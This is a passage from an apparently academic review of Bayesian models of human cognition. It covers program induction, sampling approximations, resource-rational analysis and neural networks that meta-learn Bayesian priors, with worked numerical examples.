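After learning these examples, people are more confident that the new object 0000 belongs to A than that 0010 or 1000 does, although they have seen those two labelled as A. Psychologists had usually explained this by similarity, since 0000 is the most typical A. Averaging over rules gives the same result, because both of the best short rules put 0000 in A, while each excludes either 1000 or 0010. Goodman and colleagues found that the model also matched the varied patterns of answers from individual participants, which makes sense if different people settle on different rules. As in the number game, a model that uses only rules can produce judgments that seem to be based on similarity.

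### Learning a character from one example

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used programs to explain how people can learn an unfamiliar written character from one example. In its model, a character is a procedure for drawing it. The procedure specifies the number of strokes, the simple pen movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to earlier ones. Running it again gives a slightly different drawing of the same character. The model learned which movements and arrangements are common from drawings people made when copying characters from 30 alphabets.

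In the main test, people and models were given one image of a new character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People made errors on 4.5% of trials, the program-based model on 3.3%, and the best neural network in the comparison on 8.0%. The program-based model could also draw new examples of a character. Judges asked to tell its drawings from people's were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

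The recognition test no longer favours the program-based approach. In 2017 Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported a neural network with an error rate of 1.5% on it, using only the images, so a machine doesn't need programs to recognise a character from one example. The more lasting argument for that approach is that a single representation explains how people can recognise a character, divide it into strokes, draw it again and invent others in the same style. But much of that representation came from the researchers, who decided that characters consist of strokes and gave the model recordings of how people moved the pen.

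### The cost of flexible programs

Such an expressive language makes the search much harder. Even objects with only four two-valued features can be divided into two categories in 65,536 ways, and there is no limit to the number of possible programs that can repeat steps or call other programs. A prior that favours short programs keeps the probabilities manageable, but a learner still needs a way to find a good one.

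Evaluating each hypothesis can also take a lot of computation. Standard methods for inferring the weights of colliding objects simulate the collision with different weights, which can require hundreds or thousands of simulations. People seem to need only a handful. Smith and colleagues suggest that people start with a good guess based on what they can see and then improve it. Similarly, the model of handwritten characters traced the lines in the image to find plausible strokes, and kept only the five best programs it found. How people might approximate such inferences is partly a question about algorithms, but some researchers think that the search itself explains features of learning.

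Children learn the first few number words one at a time. For months, a child may be able to hand over one object when asked, but not two or three. The child then learns "two" and later "three", and soon afterwards seems to understand how counting works for all the number words they can recite. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) models this as a change from one program to another. The early programs recognise sets of one, two or three objects separately. The final program is recursive, meaning that it uses itself as a step. If there is one object, it returns "one". Otherwise, it removes an object, counts the rest, and returns the next word in the list.

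The recursive program has a lower prior, and it fits the data only slightly better while nearly all the examples involve small sets. As examples of larger sets accumulate, its better fit outweighs its lower prior, and the model switches to it. The switch is sudden even though the data change gradually. But the researchers gave the model recursion and the list of number words, and they used a computer search to find the promising programs in advance. They showed why a child should switch at about that point, but not how a child first thinks of the recursive program.

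Changing the language can make such discoveries easier. Chandra and colleagues describe a 2021 system by Kevin Ellis and colleagues that looks for recurring patterns in programs it has already written and turns each into a new basic term. Programs that were too long to find then become short. Learning the term "thinks" might similarly help a child develop a theory of mind, and hearing other people use the word might suggest the term. In *The Child as Hacker* (2020), Joshua Rule, Tenenbaum and Piantadosi compare children with programmers more broadly. Programmers make their code faster, shorter or easier to reuse as well as more accurate, and they have many techniques for doing so besides making random changes. This is an appealing description of learning, but it adds many possible goals and techniques, and so far it is more a research programme than a tested theory.

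### Using language models to write the program

Adults can reason about a situation they have only just heard described, so they must be able to build a suitable model in seconds. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) propose that understanding language involves translating it into probabilistic programs. They use a large language model for the translation. Background information becomes part of the program, a statement such as who won a tug-of-war match becomes a condition that the program's runs must satisfy, and a question becomes something to calculate from those runs. Bayesian inference in the program then gives the answer.

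Chandra and colleagues built a version that decides whether to use memo. They gave it a story about Travis, who lives in San Diego, looks up which University of California campus his friend Rachel attends, and buys a plane ticket. They then asked whether Travis thinks she studies at Irvine. The language model listed nine campuses and estimated how attractive it would be to drive, take a train or fly to each one. It then wrote a short memo program to infer the destination from the ticket. It rated driving to Irvine at 4 and flying there at −2, but driving to Berkeley at 1 and flying there at 5. If Travis chooses the same way as Ali, those ratings give Irvine a probability of about 0.0006 and Berkeley 0.27. When asked only whether one drive was faster than another, the system wrote ordinary code without memo.

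The inference is exact, but it depends on the language model's choice of campuses, means of transport and ratings. Chandra and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept. To test whether people reason this way, researchers would have to check whether people's judgments change with the program's assumptions. Brain imaging provides some support for the division of labour. Regions involved in theory of mind respond strongly to stories about what people think and much less to stories about physical representations such as photographs, while language-processing regions respond about equally to both.

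Wong and colleagues were also responding to the language models of 2023, which could solve a problem and then fail after a trivial change to it. Language models have since become far better at reasoning, so this is no longer a strong reason for having a separate program do the inference. A different difficulty with the proposal, as an account of people, is that the language model learned to translate stories into programs from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, including a great deal of computer code. A child has to acquire the ability in some other way.

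## How a limited mind could approximate the ideal inference

Exact Bayesian inference requires summing over every hypothesis, and the number of hypotheses quickly becomes unmanageable. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten objects into groups and more than three million possible causal graphs for six variables. The number of possible probabilistic programs has no upper limit. A computer can calculate the exact posterior for a small laboratory task, but hardly anyone thinks people do this for everyday problems. A Bayesian theory of the mind therefore needs to explain how people get close enough to the right answer with limited time and memory.

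### Why approximation is not enough

The usual answer to the intractability of exact inference is that people only approximate the posterior. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij objected that approximation alone does not solve the problem.

Their example is finding the most probable explanation. Given a causal graph and some observations, the reasoner has to find the most probable way to label a set of hypotheses true or false. Thirty hypotheses can be labeled in more than a billion ways. The task is NP-hard, which means that any method that solved every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found a quick method. "Quickly" here means that the time grows as some fixed power of the problem's size, instead of, say, doubling with each extra hypothesis.

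Even finding a combination that is almost as probable as the best one is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

Sampling programs nevertheless often run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these programs do well only on some inputs, whereas the psychological models allow any input. They propose restricting the models. For example, exact inference is manageable in graphs with a low treewidth, which roughly means that the connections are mostly local. It takes time proportional to cʷ × n, where c is the number of values a variable can have, w is the treewidth and n is the number of variables. For 100 yes-or-no variables, that is about 800 steps if the treewidth is 3 and about 10¹⁷ if it is 50.

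Kwisthout and van Rooij developed this reply in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*. They point out that an "approximate" answer could be one nearly as probable as the best answer, one that resembles it, or one that has a high chance of being it. An answer can meet one of these criteria but not another. For example, a doctor's second choice of diagnosis may be almost as probable as the first but call for completely different treatment.

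They then analyse a reasoner who wants the explanation that is best in the largest number of possible situations, each of which specifies every detail the reasoner has not observed. The reasoner imagines a random situation, finds the best explanation in it, repeats this several times and goes with the majority. If one explanation is best in 80% of situations, the majority of five samples will be right 94% of the time. If it is best in only 51% and a single rival is best in the rest, being right 95% of the time takes almost 7,000 samples. Sampling is therefore practical when the unobserved details seldom change which explanation is best, as long as the graph has a low treewidth and its variables have few values. Exact inference remains intractable under the same conditions, so approximation does help here.

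It is uncertain whether human beliefs meet these conditions. Kwisthout and van Rooij note that computer programs that learn graphs with a low treewidth are less likely to mistake noise for structure, and suggest that human learning may have the same property. They knew of no study that had measured how often unobserved details matter in people's causal beliefs. The mathematics is also unfinished. Kwisthout (2016) observes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that researchers know much less about which restrictions make approximate inference tractable than about which make exact inference tractable. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) separates the question of whether any efficient algorithm can carry out the Bayesian objective from the question of how a limited agent should best depart from it.

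### Remembered examples

A sampling approximation estimates the posterior from a limited number of random draws. Drawing from the posterior directly is often hard, so statisticians sometimes draw from an easier distribution and give each draw a weight to correct for the difference. They call this importance sampling. If the easier distribution is the prior, the weights are simply the likelihoods:

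estimate = Σ f(hⱼ) × P(d|hⱼ) / Σ P(d|hⱼ)

Each hⱼ is one of the sampled hypotheses, and f(hⱼ) is whatever the person wants to know about it.

Suppose someone remembers four cakes that took 30, 40, 60 and 90 minutes to bake, and has to predict the total time for a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes. As in the predictions about movies and life spans, the likelihood of a total time T is 1/T if T is at least 45 minutes and zero otherwise. The first two cakes therefore get no weight, and the other two get weights of 1/60 and 1/90, a ratio of 3 to 2. The estimate is the weighted average, 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72 minutes.

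*Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference* (Shi, Griffiths and colleagues, 2010) showed that psychologists had been using this formula for decades. In an exemplar model, people store examples and judge something new by averaging over them, giving more weight to those that resemble it. The result approximates Bayesian inference if the stored examples are a random sample of what occurs in the world and if similarity is proportional to the likelihood. People then don't need to represent the prior as a distribution, because they can use the stored examples instead.

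Shi and colleagues tested how many examples this takes. Vowels near the centre of a category such as "ee" sound more alike than vowels near the boundary between two categories, even when the physical differences are equal. A Bayesian listener should show this effect, because an unclear sound probably came from near the centre of a category. They compared simulated listeners with data from 18 people who had heard 13 evenly spaced vowels. The simulation showed the effect with 10 remembered sounds and closely matched the combined data with 50. The simulated listeners did not need to know which category any remembered sound belonged to, which may explain why six-month-olds show the effect while they are still learning the categories.

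Importance sampling works badly when the evidence points to something the person has rarely encountered, because the posterior then lies where the prior has little probability. Nearly all the weight falls on a few examples, or there are none to use. Mozer's simulated people had this problem when they had to predict the life span of a 96-year-old. The method therefore suits problems where the data are noisy or scarce.

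### Adjusting a guess

Another family of methods, Markov chain Monte Carlo, needs no store of examples. The oldest version, which physicists devised in 1953, moves from one hypothesis to another:

1. Start with any hypothesis.
2. Propose a small random change to it.
3. Multiply the prior by the likelihood for both the old and the new hypothesis. If the new product is higher, adopt the new hypothesis. If it is lower, adopt it with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.
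4. Go back to step 2, keeping a record of the hypotheses visited.

In the example of John's cough, the product of prior and likelihood was 0.08 for a cold and 0.005 for heartburn. Someone who is considering a cold and then thinks of heartburn switches to it with probability 1/16. Someone who is considering heartburn and then thinks of a cold always switches. If both changes come to mind equally often, the person will spend 16 times as long on the cold as on heartburn in the long run, which is the ratio of the two posteriors. The person never has to compute the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule. This saves little work with three diseases but a great deal with 10⁴⁶ causal graphs, where each step compares only two graphs that might differ by a single arrow.

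As a psychological theory, this describes a person who keeps modifying one idea. The early hypotheses depend heavily on the starting point, and each one resembles the one before. Statisticians deal with this by running the procedure for a long time and discarding the early hypotheses. A person who has to answer soon cannot do that, so their answer should be biased towards their first guess.

### Keeping a hypothesis until the evidence tells against it

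In *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) proposed a method for learning from evidence that arrives one piece at a time. The learner starts with one hypothesis drawn from the prior. After each observation, the learner keeps the hypothesis with a probability equal to the likelihood of that observation, and otherwise draws a new one from the current posterior. The new draw may be the same hypothesis.

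A group of children can give answers that match the Bayesian prediction even if each child has only one idea at a time and tends to stick to it. For example, 180 children might try to work out the colour of a block that has lost its cover. They know that red blocks activate a machine 5 times in 6, green ones 3 times in 6 and blue ones once in 6. At first, 60 children guess each colour. The block then activates the machine, and each child keeps their guess with a probability equal to the chance that a block of that colour would activate it. So 50 of those who guessed red keep their guess, along with 30 who guessed green and 10 who guessed blue. The other 90 draw a new guess from the posterior, which is 5/9 for red, 3/9 for green and 1/9 for blue, adding another 50, 30 and 10. The totals are 100, 60 and 20, in the same proportions as the posterior. Bonawitz and colleagues proved that this match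 holds generally.

A group would also match that prediction if everyone drew a new hypothesis after every observation, but individuals would then change their minds more often. In the first experiment, 36 four- and five-year-olds and 60 adults guessed which coloured blocks would make others light up, saw one demonstration and guessed again. Their combined answers fitted the posterior well, with correlations of 0.92 for children and 0.97 for adults. Of the 15 children whose first guess was consistent with the demonstration, only 2 changed it, although fresh draws would have led 42% to do so. Among adults, 3 of 20 changed theirs, compared with a predicted 62%.

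In the second experiment, participants saw the uncovered block tested four times. Adults again tended to keep their guesses, as the method predicts, but children switched more often, and fresh draws fitted their answers better. Bonawitz and colleagues suspected that when the same adult keeps asking the same question, children conclude that their answer was wrong. In a third experiment, with 40 other children, a new person who had not heard the earlier guesses asked each time. These children kept their guesses more often, and Win-Stay, Lose-Sample fitted better. This supports the explanation, but it also shows how easily a social cue can change the pattern meant to reveal the algorithm.

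The method reduces how often the learner has to draw from the posterior, but it doesn't explain how the learner makes each draw. Each draw also has to take account of all the evidence so far. In another test, 20 adults saw a block activate the machine eight times and then fail twice. More than 90% still thought the block was red, whereas a version of the method that used only the last two trials predicted that they would suddenly change their minds.

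### How many samples are worth drawing?

Mozer and colleagues argued that people who rely on two examples are not Bayesian in any useful sense, and statisticians do often use hundreds or thousands of samples. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) replied in *One and Done?* that choosing between two actions takes very few samples, even though estimating a probability accurately takes many.

Suppose that the posterior probability that the left-hand road is faster is 0.7. Someone who knows this always goes left and is right 70% of the time. Someone who imagines the traffic once, by drawing a single sample from the posterior, goes left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. The chance of being correct is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. With more samples, the person goes with the majority. If q is the chance that the majority favours the left, the chance of being correct is

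0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

With three samples, q is 0.784 and the person is right about 61% of the time.

But imagining traffic takes time. The table assumes that acting on a decision takes 10 seconds and each sample takes 1 second. The last column applies when each mistake cancels out one correct decision.

| Samples | Chance of being correct | Seconds per decision | Correct decisions per hour | Correct minus wrong decisions per hour |
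|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 10 | 180 | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 11 | 190 | 52 |
| 3 | 61% | 13 | 170 | 63 |
| 5 | 63% | 15 | 152 | 65 |
| 7 | 65% | 17 | 138 | 63 |

One sample produces the most correct decisions per hour. If mistakes are costly, five samples are best, though three are almost as good.

Extra samples help most when the posterior is about 0.7. Near 0.5, no number of samples improves the odds much, and near 1, the first sample is nearly always right. A person doesn't know the posterior in advance, so Vul and colleagues averaged over all possible values, weighting them equally. On average, one sample is correct 67% of the time, three samples 70% and the full posterior 75%. Given these figures, if mistakes carry no penalty, one sample is the best choice when acting takes between 3 and 39 times as long as sampling. If each mistake cancels out a correct decision, one sample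 is the best choice up to a ratio of 9.

People should also stop sampling very early if they stop once one option is far enough ahead, rather than fixing the number of samples beforehand. With up to 32 options, one sample is still often best, although the ideal number rises with the logarithm of the number of options. Response times rise in the same way, which psychologists call Hick's law. For continuous choices, such as where to aim a ball of paper at a bin, many samples are worthwhile only when the task is moderately difficult, because careful aim is unnecessary if the bin is directly under the hand and useless if it is extremely far away.

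Relying on a few samples can be disastrous when a rare outcome is terrible. Someone who imagines only one outcome before playing Russian roulette will overlook the bullet five times out of six. Vul and colleagues suggest that people may deliberately over-sample extreme outcomes, which would also explain why such events come to mind so easily. They don't claim that all judgments rest on a few samples, since people seem to use much more of the posterior in vision, in movement, and when rating how likely something is.

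A larger reservation is that each sample in this analysis is an independent draw from the exact posterior. Vul and colleagues accept that producing one might take a long calculation. With Markov chain Monte Carlo, it could take many steps. If a sample took 5 seconds in the example above, deciding from one sample would give only 139 correct decisions per hour, and guessing would be better. The analysis makes a strong case that a few good samples are enough for most choices, but it does not answer Kwisthout's objection, because getting even one good sample may be intractable.

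### Probability matching

Suppose a light on the left comes on in 70% of trials and one on the right in the other 30%, in random order. The best strategy is to predict "left" every time. People often predict "left" about 70% of the time instead, and are right only 58% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching, and someone who draws one sample per decision would do exactly the same.

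If that is the reason, people should match less when more is at stake, because extra samples are then worth the time. Vul and colleagues tested this with 25 earlier studies. They measured the stakes as the extra money a person could expect from always choosing the likelier option instead of matching. At 10 cents for each correct answer, for example, the difference in the case above is 1.2 cents per trial. They then worked out how many samples would produce the choices people made. The number of samples correlated with the stakes at 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

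This is reasonable evidence that people try harder when the effort is worthwhile. The evidence that trying harder means drawing more samples is weaker, because the number of samples is estimated from the same choices it is supposed to explain. Someone looking for a pattern in the lights would also vary their predictions, and might give up sooner when mistakes matter more.

Repeated guesses provide a better test. Vul and Harold Pashler found that a person's two guesses about the same fact are less alike if more time passes between them. Other researchers found that they are also less alike in people with poor working memory. Both results make sense if people reuse samples they still remember. But when Vul and colleagues asked people to estimate the price of items such as a diamond ring several times, each person's guesses varied much less than real prices do. The participants may have been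 reusing samples, or may have known about very few rings.

### Levels between computation and algorithm

Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) turned this way of thinking into a general method in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*. Resource-rational analysis explains a mental process as the best use of limited time, memory and computation. It has four steps:

1. State the problem and its ideal solution.
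2. Specify some basic mental operations, such as drawing a sample, and what each one costs.
3. Among the algorithms that use those operations, find the one with the best balance between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare it with what people do, and revise the assumptions.

The third step looks for the sequence of operations with the highest value, where

value = expected utility of the resulting decision − cost of computing it

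In the example with the two roads, a person who draws one sample makes 0.053 correct decisions per second. Drawing two more samples is not worth it, because they raise the chance of being correct by 0.034 but take two seconds, in which the person could have made 0.105 correct decisions elsewhere.

Anderson's rational analysis also allowed for limits on computation, but included them in the definition of the problem. Griffiths and colleagues prefer to leave the limits out of Marr's computational level and add them gradually at the levels below. At the first of these, the researcher might assume only that people can draw samples from the posterior. At the next, the researcher asks how people produce the samples, perhaps from remembered examples or by adjusting a guess, and what each method requires. Further levels add more realistic limits until the model describes a psychological process.

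Separating the ideal inference from its approximation lets researchers tell which assumption explains which behaviour. Anderson's model of categorization placed objects in groups one at a time and never revised those placements. Adam Sanborn and colleagues replaced that shortcut with sampling methods. With many samples, the new model approached the ideal solution. With few, the order of the objects affected the result, as it does for people. Comparing the versions shows that this order effect comes from the shortage of samples, not from how the model defines the problem.

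A model that borrows a method from statistics is not necessarily resource-rational. Griffiths and colleagues call such a model rational only in a weak sense, since it gives the right answer with unlimited samples but may not make the best use of a few. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) do not claim that people's heuristics are perfectly resource-rational.

### Anchoring

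In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimates were 25 for people who had seen 10 and 45 for people who had seen 65. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number, or anchor, and adjust too little.

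A person using Markov chain Monte Carlo would do the same if each adjustment took effort. Suppose an anchor is 40 points from the estimate the person would reach after unlimited thought, and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining gap on average. The first removes 8 points, the next 6.4, and so on, until another adjustment is no longer worth the effort. If an adjustment is worth the effort only when it removes at least 3 points, the person should stop after five, about 13 points short. If it must remove at least 6, the person should stop after two, almost 26 points short.

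In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this in two experiments that varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors separately. People adjusted less when time was penalized more heavily and more when errors were, whether they had come up with the anchor themselves or been given it. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, because the researchers set the penalties themselves and the theory predicted the direction of both effects. The theory explains why people stop adjusting early, but not why they would start with a number from a wheel. Being asked to compare the percentage with that number may make it the first guess that comes to mind, but a sensible reasoner would have better places to start.

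### Conjunction errors and conservatism

Sampling could also explain mistakes in stating probabilities. In 2020 Jian-Qiao Zhu, Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed a model called the Bayesian sampler. People imagine N cases, count the number S in which the event happens, and correct for having so few cases by moving the proportion towards one half:

estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

The correction is sensible because someone who has imagined an event three times out of three should not be certain it will happen. The strength of the correction depends on β.

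This can produce a conjunction fallacy. Suppose that β is 1, that an event has a probability of 0.10, and that the probability of it happening together with a second event is 0.08. A person who imagines ten cases to judge the single event will estimate its probability at (1 + 1)/12 on average, or 0.17. If the combination is harder to imagine and the person manages only four cases, the average estimate for it is (0.32 + 1)/6, or 0.22. The person rates the combination as more probable, although every sample came from a consistent set of beliefs. The model also predicts that this error will not appear in the average judgment when the single event has a probability above one half. The average estimate for that event then stays above one half, while the estimate for the combination is either below one half or pulled down further towards it.

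The same correction produces conservatism. A person with a β of 1 who imagines six cases and gets the same answer each time will estimate its probability as 7/8, or about 0.88. Edwards's participants gave similar estimates when they should have been almost certain.

However, a rival model fits much of the same data. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had proposed that people count remembered cases correctly except for random errors in reading their memories. Their model and the Bayesian sampler make the same average predictions for the probability of a single event, of two events together, and of at least one of two events. Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain if it is cold, and in two experiments the Bayesian sampler predicted people's average answers better. Which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on how many samples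 the researchers assumed.

Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) derived conservatism in a different way in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, without assuming any particular algorithm. They supposed that changing one's mind takes computation, and more of it for a larger change. The person chooses new beliefs that minimize

distance from the correct posterior + λ × distance from the old beliefs

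where λ is the cost of computing and both distances are standard measures from information theory. The solution is

new belief in h ∝ P(h) × P(d|h)^(1/(1+λ))

If computing carries no penalty, λ is zero and this is Bayes' rule. Otherwise, people raise the likelihood to a power below one, as in the simple model that Edwards fitted to his data. When λ is 1, the power is one half, and someone who draws four more red chips than blue from one of the 70–30 bags would give odds of 5.4 to 1 instead of 30 to 1, or a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.97.

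Zhu and colleagues combined the results of eight papers on bookbag experiments and found an average power of 0.47 for the likelihood and 0.90 for the prior. The first figure fits the theory well, but the theory predicts 1 for the second, which was reliably lower, so people also slightly neglected their earlier beliefs. The theory also does not explain the overreaction that Phillips and Edwards found when evidence was nearly worthless, because λ cannot be negative, so the power cannot exceed 1. A longer version, *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025), reports that the theory's predictions agree with those of several models of the underlying process. This makes the theory more general, but the shared predictions cannot be used to tell which process people use.

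### Can anyone measure the costs?

All these explanations depend on how much time or effort computation takes, which researchers usually estimate from behaviour or assume. Vul and colleagues speculate that acting takes about ten times as long as drawing a sample in a typical experiment, because a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds. Zhu and colleagues did not measure λ separately, so the value of 0.47 could reflect the effort of computing or anything else that makes people underuse evidence.

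The type of cost matters as well as its size. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* analyses a person who uses a series of coin flips to estimate how often the coin lands heads. If precise beliefs are costly, the person forgets old flips and overestimates small probabilities on average, whereas a cost on unpredictability leads the person to underestimate them. A researcher who chose the type of cost after seeing the data could therefore explain either error.

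Experiments that change people's incentives avoid much of this problem, as the work on anchoring shows. Their results support the claim that people trade accuracy against effort, although many theories of effort would predict changes in the same directions. Testing predictions about the exact amount of thought requires a separate measure of how long each step takes. Response times might provide one, as they did for people's mental simulations of a moving ball.

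It is also unclear how anyone finds the best algorithm. Working out the value of every possible computation would be harder than the original problem, and a person who did so would need to decide how long to spend on that too. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that evolution, development and learning could gradually tune a person's habits without the person calculating anything. Simple habits may be good enough. Stopping when one option is far enough ahead requires only a running count, and in Vul's calculations it performs about as well as the best fixed number of samples, or slightly better. Thinking slightly too much or too little often makes little difference too. In the example where errors were heavily penalized, three, five and seven samples gave nearly the same result.

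If experience sets these habits, they should suit the situations people have met most often. They could then lead people to think too little about an unfamiliar danger and too long about a trivial choice that looks important. Such mistakes would be compatible with the theory, but only if researchers had independent evidence about the situations where people acquired the habits.

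## Neural networks that learn to make Bayesian inferences

Someone who approximates a posterior by sampling has to come up with hypotheses for each new question. A neural network trained on enough similar problems can skip this step and go straight from the evidence to an answer close to the Bayesian one. Researchers now use such networks as models of human learning, although many psychologists long regarded neural networks and Bayesian models as rival theories of the mind.

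### What the two sides disagreed about

In 2010, Bayesian and connectionist researchers set out their positions in two articles in the same journal. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, recommended starting from the problem and its ideal solution, then asking how the mind and brain approximate it. In this approach, hypotheses can take any form, so researchers can test whether a tree, a map or a grammar best explains people's inferences. Griffiths and colleagues thought connectionists had ruled out most of these options by assuming that all knowledge consists of connection weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit in a network affects another.

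McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, compared the mind to an anthill. Ants carry grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up in the nest, and this simple habit creates an elaborate network of tunnels that no ant planned. In the same way, people might speak as if they had chosen a grammar when they had only adjusted their connection weights. A researcher who asks how people select the right grammar would then be studying a problem that people don't solve.

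Part of this dispute is about levels of analysis. Griffiths and colleagues intend their models as computational-level descriptions, and they show that the same framework can describe an ordinary neural network. Each setting of the weights is a hypothesis, the network's errors measure how improbable the data are under that hypothesis, and a preference for small weights acts as a prior. Adjusting the weights to reduce the errors is a search for a probable hypothesis, even though the network never evaluates the whole hypothesis space. Griffiths et al. (2024) argue that Bayesian models and neural networks are complementary because they belong to different levels.

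McClelland and colleagues object that the computational level leaves out too much. They cite an experiment in which people who had time to make explicit predictions drew correct causal inferences, while people who had to respond very quickly seemed to learn simple associations. The two tasks had the same statistics and therefore the same ideal solution. Griffiths and colleagues reply that people can use different mechanisms when the demands differ. Resource-rational analysis would predict this, so the two sides need not disagree about the result.

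Other disagreements are about facts. McClelland and colleagues reject the argument that people can immediately reorganize their beliefs when they hear that a dolphin is a mammal. They argue that people can memorize the statement, but that deep changes to their concepts take years and the old knowledge survives alongside the new. Experimenters could test this by checking which other beliefs about dolphins change, and how soon.

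They also disagree about whether some behaviour involves hypotheses at all. If an adult repeatedly hides a toy in one place and then hides it in another, infants of 8 to 10 months often still reach for the first place. The traditional explanation is that infants do not yet believe objects exist independently of their own actions. McClelland and colleagues favour a model of how the brain plans reaching movements, in which earlier reaches leave a trace that pulls the next one in the same direction. The model correctly predicted that infants would make the error even when there was no toy, and that changing their posture between reaches would prevent it. These results are good evidence against the traditional explanation but weaker evidence against Bayesian models, because Bayesian researchers had not concentrated on this task.

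### Practising on imaginary problems

A network can acquire a Bayesian model's behaviour by practising on problems that the model generates:

1. Pick a hypothesis at random from the prior.
2. Use it to generate some examples, a new question and the correct answer.
3. Show the network the examples and the question, but not the hypothesis, and have it give a probability for each possible answer.
4. Adjust the weights so that the correct answer would have received a higher probability.
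5. Repeat with a new hypothesis.

The simplified number game, with its four equally probable hypotheses (powers of two, squares, multiples of four and even numbers), shows why this works. Suppose each hypothesis comes up in 30,000 practice problems, and each problem gives one example and asks whether 32 fits the same hypothesis. The example will be 16 in about 5,000 of the problems based on powers of two, since 16 is one of six powers of two in the game. It will also be 16 in about 3,000 of the problems based on squares, 1,200 of those based on multiples of four and 600 of those based on even numbers. These roughly 9,800 problems look identical to the network, and the answer is "yes" in 69% of them, since only the 3,000 based on squares exclude 32.

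The network's penalty on each problem is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. If "yes" is correct 69% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.69. Averaging over the four hypotheses also gives 0.69, although the network never computes that average. The same holds for any hypothesis space, because the more probable hypotheses produce more of the problems that contain the examples.

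In practice, most sets of examples never come up during training. There are almost four million ways to choose four numbers from 1 to 100, so the network has to generalize from similar sets, and nothing guarantees that it will do so correctly. The objection that exact inference is intractable also applies. Unless there is a quick method for every NP-hard problem, a network that always answers quickly must get some cases wrong, though it could do well on the kinds of problem it was trained on.

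### Learning languages from a few examples

In this procedure, the weights stay fixed after training, and the network receives new examples as part of its input. Another method trains the network's starting weights so that it can learn each new task quickly by adjusting them further. The review *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) connects both methods to Bayesian inference and describes the second method's starting weights as a learned prior.

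McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used the second method. Their prior covered artificial languages (sets of strings such as AB, ABAB and ABABAB) and favoured those with short descriptions. They picked a language, trained a copy of the network on some of its strings and tested the copy on others. They changed the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would make fewer errors. They repeated these steps for 25,000 languages.

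The network then learned 56 new languages from about as few examples as an earlier Bayesian model had needed. An identical network without this preparation needed about ten times as many examples. The Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, and the network took at most two and a half minutes.

This speed allowed McCoy and Griffiths to train the network on 8.5 million words that parents said to their children, which would have been impractical with the Bayesian model. They measured its performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network chooses between when predicting the next one. The preparation reduced perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67. The reduction was larger, from 57.4 to 51.2, for a small network trained on a thirty-second of the data. The preparation also generally helped with deeply nested sentences, such as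 "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", as one would expect after training on repeating patterns.

It is less clear that the network had acquired the Bayesian prior. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) first trained some networks mostly on simple languages and others mostly on more complex ones, and both groups learned new languages equally well. Initial training on a single language could work as well as training on 5,000, provided that the language required something like counting, such as one made up of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order. A type of network that cannot learn to count gained nothing from the initial training. Goodale and colleagues conclude that the networks had acquired useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity. However,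 they did not look for counters inside the networks, and counting also helps with several of their nine test languages.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, found that the network's success depended on stopping its training on each new language early. With further training, it fitted the examples better but predicted new strings worse, whereas a prior should keep restraining a Bayesian learner however long it computes. They also tested a language in which each string is a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 a's, the network had a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it correctly predicted where a string would end only for strings with up to 38 a's. With 100,000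 training strings, the limit was still only 45. The Bayesian model had found the rule itself, which works for any length.

The network did more than memorize, since 38 is more than twice the length of the longest string it had seen. People would also have trouble with 39 a's unless they deliberately counted them. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that the network has the Bayesian model's prior than against using the network as a model of human learning.

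### Training on a Bayesian model, then on people

In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) applied this approach to concepts. In a 2026 study, Lake and colleagues first train a network with 30 million weights on problems from a Bayesian model, using the method with fixed weights. They then train it on people's answers as well, and keep the version that best predicts a separate set of human answers. This second stage can change the network's prior or its likelihoods, or make it depart from Bayesian inference altogether.

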